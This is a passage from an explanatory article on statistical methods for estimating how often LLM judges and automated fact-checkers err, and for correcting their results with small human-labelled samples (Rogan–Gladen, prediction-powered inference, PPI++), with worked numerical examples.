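Other methods try to estimate each checker's error rate from how often the checkers agree. In 2014, Emmanouil Platanios and colleagues described "agreement equations" for this purpose. With two possible verdicts, two checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is the share of claims on which both are wrong. This is always true, but it is one equation with three unknowns. If the errors are independent, e₁₂ equals e₁ × e₂. Three checkers then give three equations, one for each pair, with three unknown error rates.

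Suppose each pair of three checkers agrees on 68% of claims. If the checkers make errors independently, their error rates are either all 20% or all 80%. The verdicts can't show which is correct, as Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues point out, so someone has to assume that the checkers are usually right. That is often reasonable, but it is much harder to justify assuming that their errors are independent.

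Now suppose all three make the same mistake on 10% of claims and are each independently right on 80% of the rest. Each checker's true error rate is 28%. Each pair agrees on 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.68 = 71.2% of claims, and the equations give an error rate of 17%. The shared mistakes count as agreement, which makes the checkers look more accurate than they are.

In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating doctors' error rates from patient records when nobody knew the right answers. A common way to run it is to treat the majority verdict as a provisional key and estimate each person's error rates against that key. The next step is to update the key, giving more weight to the people who seem more reliable, and the process repeats until the results settle. The method allows each person to have different error rates for true and false claims. But it assumes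 that, among claims with the same correct verdict, one person's mistakes don't make another's more likely.

Kohli's judges didn't meet that assumption, and the method helped little. Compared with a simple majority vote, it lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%, raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, and made almost no difference on the other two tests. Weighting the judges by their accuracy didn't help much either, even though the weighting used the answer key.

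*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) describes a method that assumes classifiers are independent and can sometimes detect when they aren't. In one test on census data, 40% of the records belonged to one of the two categories. The method estimated 21%, further off than a majority vote's 45%, but it was better at estimating the classifiers' accuracy. The method's warning is useful but can't catch every failure. In the example above, all three pairs of checkers agree on exactly 71.2% of claims, as three independent checkers with error rates of 17% would. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a small sample of human verdicts.

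### Can consistency stand in for accuracy?

A single judge can also contradict itself, and testers can check for this without labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called SAGE. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. SAGE measures the share of pairs on which the judge's preference changes with the order, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one verdict has to change.

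When all six answers came from the same model, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the pairs. Some of this inconsistency is understandable, since the answers were often about equally good. People were inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks, and Feng and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt human labels.

The SAGE paper argues that SAGE also indicates how accurate a judge is. The evidence that it can replace labels still comes from two labelled tests. Across thirteen models, SAGE's two measures had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with results on those tests. These correlations are strong, and one of the tests was designed to catch judges that prefer attractive wrong answers. SAGE could therefore help rule out poor judges without labelled data. But the models varied widely in ability, and a better model tends to be both more consistent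 and more accurate. The correlations don't show whether the more consistent of two equally capable judges is also more accurate, or how often either is wrong.

A judge that always prefers the longer answer would score almost perfectly on both measures, because its preference would never depend on the order in which the answers are presented and its rankings would always be consistent.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how many errors a consistency test can miss. They gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims must have made a mistake, and two models that both accept both claims must have made the same one. Researchers can detect these errors without knowing which claim is true.

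But a model can also accept the false claim and reject the true one, so that its answers are consistent but both wrong. In the worked example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, and the contradiction proves that they share a mistake. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the test can't prove the shared mistake.

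Fifteen open models were tested this way on four datasets. Their written answers leaned towards "yes", which produces many contradictions. After correcting for that, the test detected between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the dataset. With probes trained on both claims of each pair, it detected between 5% and 77%. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so these figures may not apply to a checker that searches for evidence.

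A checker trained to give opposite answers to opposite claims will rarely contradict itself, even if it has become no more accurate. Almost all its remaining mistakes will be consistent ones, where it accepts a false claim and rejects the true opposite. For example, if the Tarnwick Bridge opened in 1935 or later, two checkers that both say it opened before 1935 and reject the opposite claim will pass the test despite being wrong.

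## Correcting a checker's results with a small sample checked by people

A few hundred human verdicts can provide the outside evidence that a panel of checkers lacks. The checker judges every claim, and people judge a random sample of the same claims. Testers use the sample to estimate how often the checker accepts false claims and rejects true ones, then correct its overall result. They can also attempt a similar correction without human verdicts. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes one such method, but recommends using a labelled sample when people can collect one and the checkers' errors may be related.

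### From the flagged share to the real rate

Medical screening has the same problem. The share of people who test positive is not the share who have the disease, because tests miss some cases and wrongly flag some healthy people. Rogan and Gladen published the correction now named after them in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

The correction rearranges the earlier formula for the share of claims that a checker flags. With the base rate written as the real rate and the false-positive rate as 1 − specificity, that formula becomes

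flagged share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × real rate + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

real rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a checker flags 12% of 100,000 claims, and the sample puts its sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 95%. The real rate is then

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75 = 9.3%

The denominator, Youden's index, is the share of false claims the checker flags minus the share of true claims it flags. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The correction divides any error in the flagged share by this index, so an error of one percentage point becomes 1.3 points when the index is 0.75. HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy of 52.6% on FaithBench gives an index of 0.052, which would turn the same error into 19 points. When the index is zero, the checker flags true and false claims equally often,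 so the flagged share gives no information about the real rate of false claims.

The sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine all three sources of uncertainty. With F for the flagged share among N claims, r for the real rate, s for sensitivity and t for specificity,

variance = [F(1 − F) ÷ N + r²s(1 − s) ÷ m₁ + (1 − r)²t(1 − t) ÷ m₀] ÷ (s + t − 1)²

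where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of false and true claims in the human sample. A random sample of 400 would contain about 37 false claims and 363 true ones. The 95% margin around the 9.3% is then about three points. If the sensitivity were 30% instead of 80%, the margin would be nearly ten points, more than the estimate itself.

With very few labels, the formula can give impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a checker that judged whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the specificity was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch where people had confirmed 23 defects. When a judge flags nothing, the formula can't return a rate above zero.

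### Adding the human-minus-checker difference

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity. It takes the checker's overall average and adds the average difference between the human and checker verdicts in the sample:

estimate = flagged share overall + (false share in the sample − flagged share in the sample)

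Say the checker flags 12% of all the claims. In the sample of 400 it flags 50, or 12.5%, and people find 40 false claims, or 10%. The corrected estimate of the share of claims that are false is 12% + (10% − 12.5%) = 9.5%.

The human verdicts alone would have given an estimate of 10%. But the checker flagged a slightly larger share of claims in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests the sample happened to contain a slightly larger share of false claims than the full text. The method therefore lowers the estimate.

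The method requires no assumptions about how good the checker is. A useless checker adds noise and widens the margin, but the estimate is still right on average. A later version, PPI++, limits the noise by giving the checker a weight:

estimate = false share in the sample + weight × (flagged share overall − flagged share in the sample)

A weight of one gives the original method, and a weight of zero ignores the checker. The best weight for the checker above is about 0.6, which gives 9.7%.

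The table compares the expected margins for this checker given 400 human verdicts, assuming the checker has judged so many claims that the share it flags is practically exact.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | ±2.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.5 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±2.1 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than using the human-checked sample alone, because it uses the sample only to measure the checker's error rates and discards the direct evidence of how many sampled claims were false. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the sample is random and large.

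Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human verdicts alone. For a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, this requires it to be correct on at least 85% of each. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another test, AlpacaEval. On Chatbot Arena, the correction still removed most of GPT-4.1-mini's bias. The 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

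### How many labels rare errors need

If a checker wrongly flags a share r of true claims, the chance that it flags none of n true claims is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ r. A test with no false alarms in n true claims therefore shows with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing a rate below 0.5% takes about 600 true claims with no false alarms, about 950 with one, or about 1,260 with two. GPTZero's test on 419 real references would have been too small to show this even with no false alarms.

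*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether 65,704 pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. People had labelled 164 pairs, 94 of them as not similar. GPT-5.4 called three of those 94 similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2% (95% interval about 0.7% to 9%). If GPT-5.4 called 5% of a large set similar, the Rogan–Gladen correction would lower that to 2.2%, but the uncertainty in the false-positive rate alone would allow anything from zero to 5%. The paper's published intervals account for this uncertainty.

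Measuring a checker's sensitivity requires a sample with enough false claims, but at the rate Yin estimated for PubMed Central in 2025, a random sample of 10,000 references would contain only about 27 fabricated ones. Sampling only the references that the checker passed doesn't solve the problem. If people examined 600 of those and found no fakes, up to 0.5% of the passed references could still be fake. That would be nearly 500 fakes per 100,000 references, while the expected total, including those the checker caught, is only 270.

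### At best half the labels

A checker can reduce the number of human verdicts a study needs, but only by a limited amount. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives the example of a study that would need 200 expert verdicts without a checker. If the checker's ratings explain 70% of the variation in the experts' verdicts, 65 expert verdicts and 2,000 checker ratings give the same precision. Even with unlimited checker ratings, the study would need 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 expert verdicts. If 10% of claims are false, a checker must be right on about 96.5% of true claims and about 96.5% of false claims to explain 70% of the variation, and few checkers are this accurate.

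Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that this limit applies to a broad class of methods. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. However many verdicts the judge supplies, no method in this class can make n human labels worth more than

n ÷ (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge. They then proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. In that case, using the judge can at best double the value of the human labels, which halves the number needed.

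The theorem uses plain accuracy, so a judge that passed every answer would be right exactly as often as the model. The theorem therefore applies to any judge that is no more accurate than the model, as long as it is right at least half the time.

For example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A judge catches all 100 errors but also rejects 100 correct answers, so the judge and the model are both 90% accurate. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels (ρ²) is 0.44, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate as precise as 180 human labels alone. The judge reduces the number of human labels needed by only 44%, even though it never misses an error.

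The condition is easier to meet when errors are rare. If 0.27% of references are fabricated, a checker that passes every reference is right 99.7% of the time. At its reported error rates, GPTZero's checker would be right slightly less often, 99.5% of the time, so the theorem applies to it. Combined with the checker's results, 100 human labels would be worth about 148 labels without it.

The theorem assumes that the true verdicts and the judge's verdicts are all yes or no, that the method is unbiased, and that people label a uniformly random sample. It also treats the judge as a black box, so the method can't use the content of a question to predict where the judge will err. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for prediction-powered inference with graded scores.

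In the experiments, using a model as a judge mostly reduced the number of human labels needed by less than the theorem allows. With yes-or-no verdicts, the number fell by more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The reduction can be larger when judging is much easier than answering, as it may be for a checker that has the source document. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of up to eight, instead of two.

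Choosing the sample differently can also help. When errors are rare, it makes sense to check a larger share of the flagged items and adjust the calculation to account for this. Kim found that having people review more of the types of item on which the judge was unreliable reduced the number of human labels needed by up to 13%. Dorner and colleagues tried a similar approach and rarely reduced the number by more than half.

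*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) extends the theorem to cases where developers compare two versions of the same system. The two versions usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so the judge helps less. With 80 labelled tasks, using the judge narrowed the interval by only 5%.

### When the sample stops being a good guide

Both corrections treat the human verdicts as true, so mistakes like those ClearFacts corrected in answer keys carry over into the result. If 0.27% of references are fake and people wrongly call 1% of the real ones fake, the corrected rate will be about 1.3%. People may also copy the checker's mistakes if they can see its verdicts, as they could on the labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* Hiding the verdicts is an easy precaution.

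Most prediction-powered methods assume that testers choose the sample without regard to earlier results (*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, 2026). A company that keeps labelling until the error rate looks acceptable breaks this assumption.

An old sample can also give the wrong correction when the text changes. In the earlier example, the checker flagged 12% of claims and 9.3% were false, so prediction-powered inference would on average subtract 2.7 points. If the same checker is then used on text in which only 2% of claims are false, it flags 6.5%. Subtracting the old 2.7 points gives 3.8%, nearly double the real rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct rate, (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 2%.

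*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same advantage in simulations, even though it proposes a competing method. When the share of good answers differed between the labelled sample and later use, that method's estimates were off by up to 14 points, while the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed close to the truth. If testers must reuse an old sample, the Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore the better choice despite being less precise, provided the checker's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

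They often do change when the model changes. Li studied three judges of code written by 35 published AI agents, with software tests providing the reference verdicts. The judges accepted failed code from more capable agents more often, perhaps because their failures looked more convincing. Correcting a new version's results with the old version's error rates raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of this came from noise in the estimated rates, but changes in the judge's behaviour do damage of their own:

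error in the corrected comparison = change caused by different judge errors ÷ old Youden's index

Suppose a judge's acceptance rate is four percentage points higher for the new version only because that version's failures look better. If the old index was 0.4, the corrected comparison will be off by ten points.

A correction can make a wrong ranking look more certain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared labels widened that deficit to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49. The judge's Youden's index was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval of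 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true difference.

For this reason, both Fiedler and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model. Testers should also repeat the measurement after a change to the model, the checker's prompt or the evidence it searches. If only the checker has changed, they can run the new version on claims that people have already labelled. If the model has changed, people need to label some of its new text, because the old text can't show whether the checker can handle the new model's mistakes.

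*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a test that uses fewer human labels to check whether an update has made a model worse. Both versions answer the same questions, and people label only the answers on which the versions disagree, because the others can't affect the comparison. A judge can help choose which disagreements to label, and the result stays valid even if the judge is bad, as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of being selected. The test works well for short answers that either match or don't, but it is harder to apply to long reports. It also doesn't measure how often either version is wrong.

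### One claim among 100,000

The checker in the first example flagged 12,000 of 100,000 claims. About 7,500 of those are false, so a flagged claim has a 62% chance of being false. Of the 88,000 claims it passed, about 1,900, or 2.1%, are false. The human-checked sample provides estimates of these averages, but it doesn't identify the 1,900 false claims. The chances may also be very different between types of claim, such as those about dates and those about people who share a name, and a sample of 400 is too small to measure many such groups separately.

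Mistakes can also cancel out, as they did for one of FActScore's estimators. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, about 12% of the checker's verdicts were wrong, but its overall rate was off by only four percentage points because it made 16 mistakes in one direction and eight in the other.

Prediction-powered inference would give the right rate on average even if a program flagged 12% of claims at random. But the program's verdict on a single claim, such as the Tarnwick Bridge's opening year, would be useless, so an editor who wanted to print the year would have to look it up.
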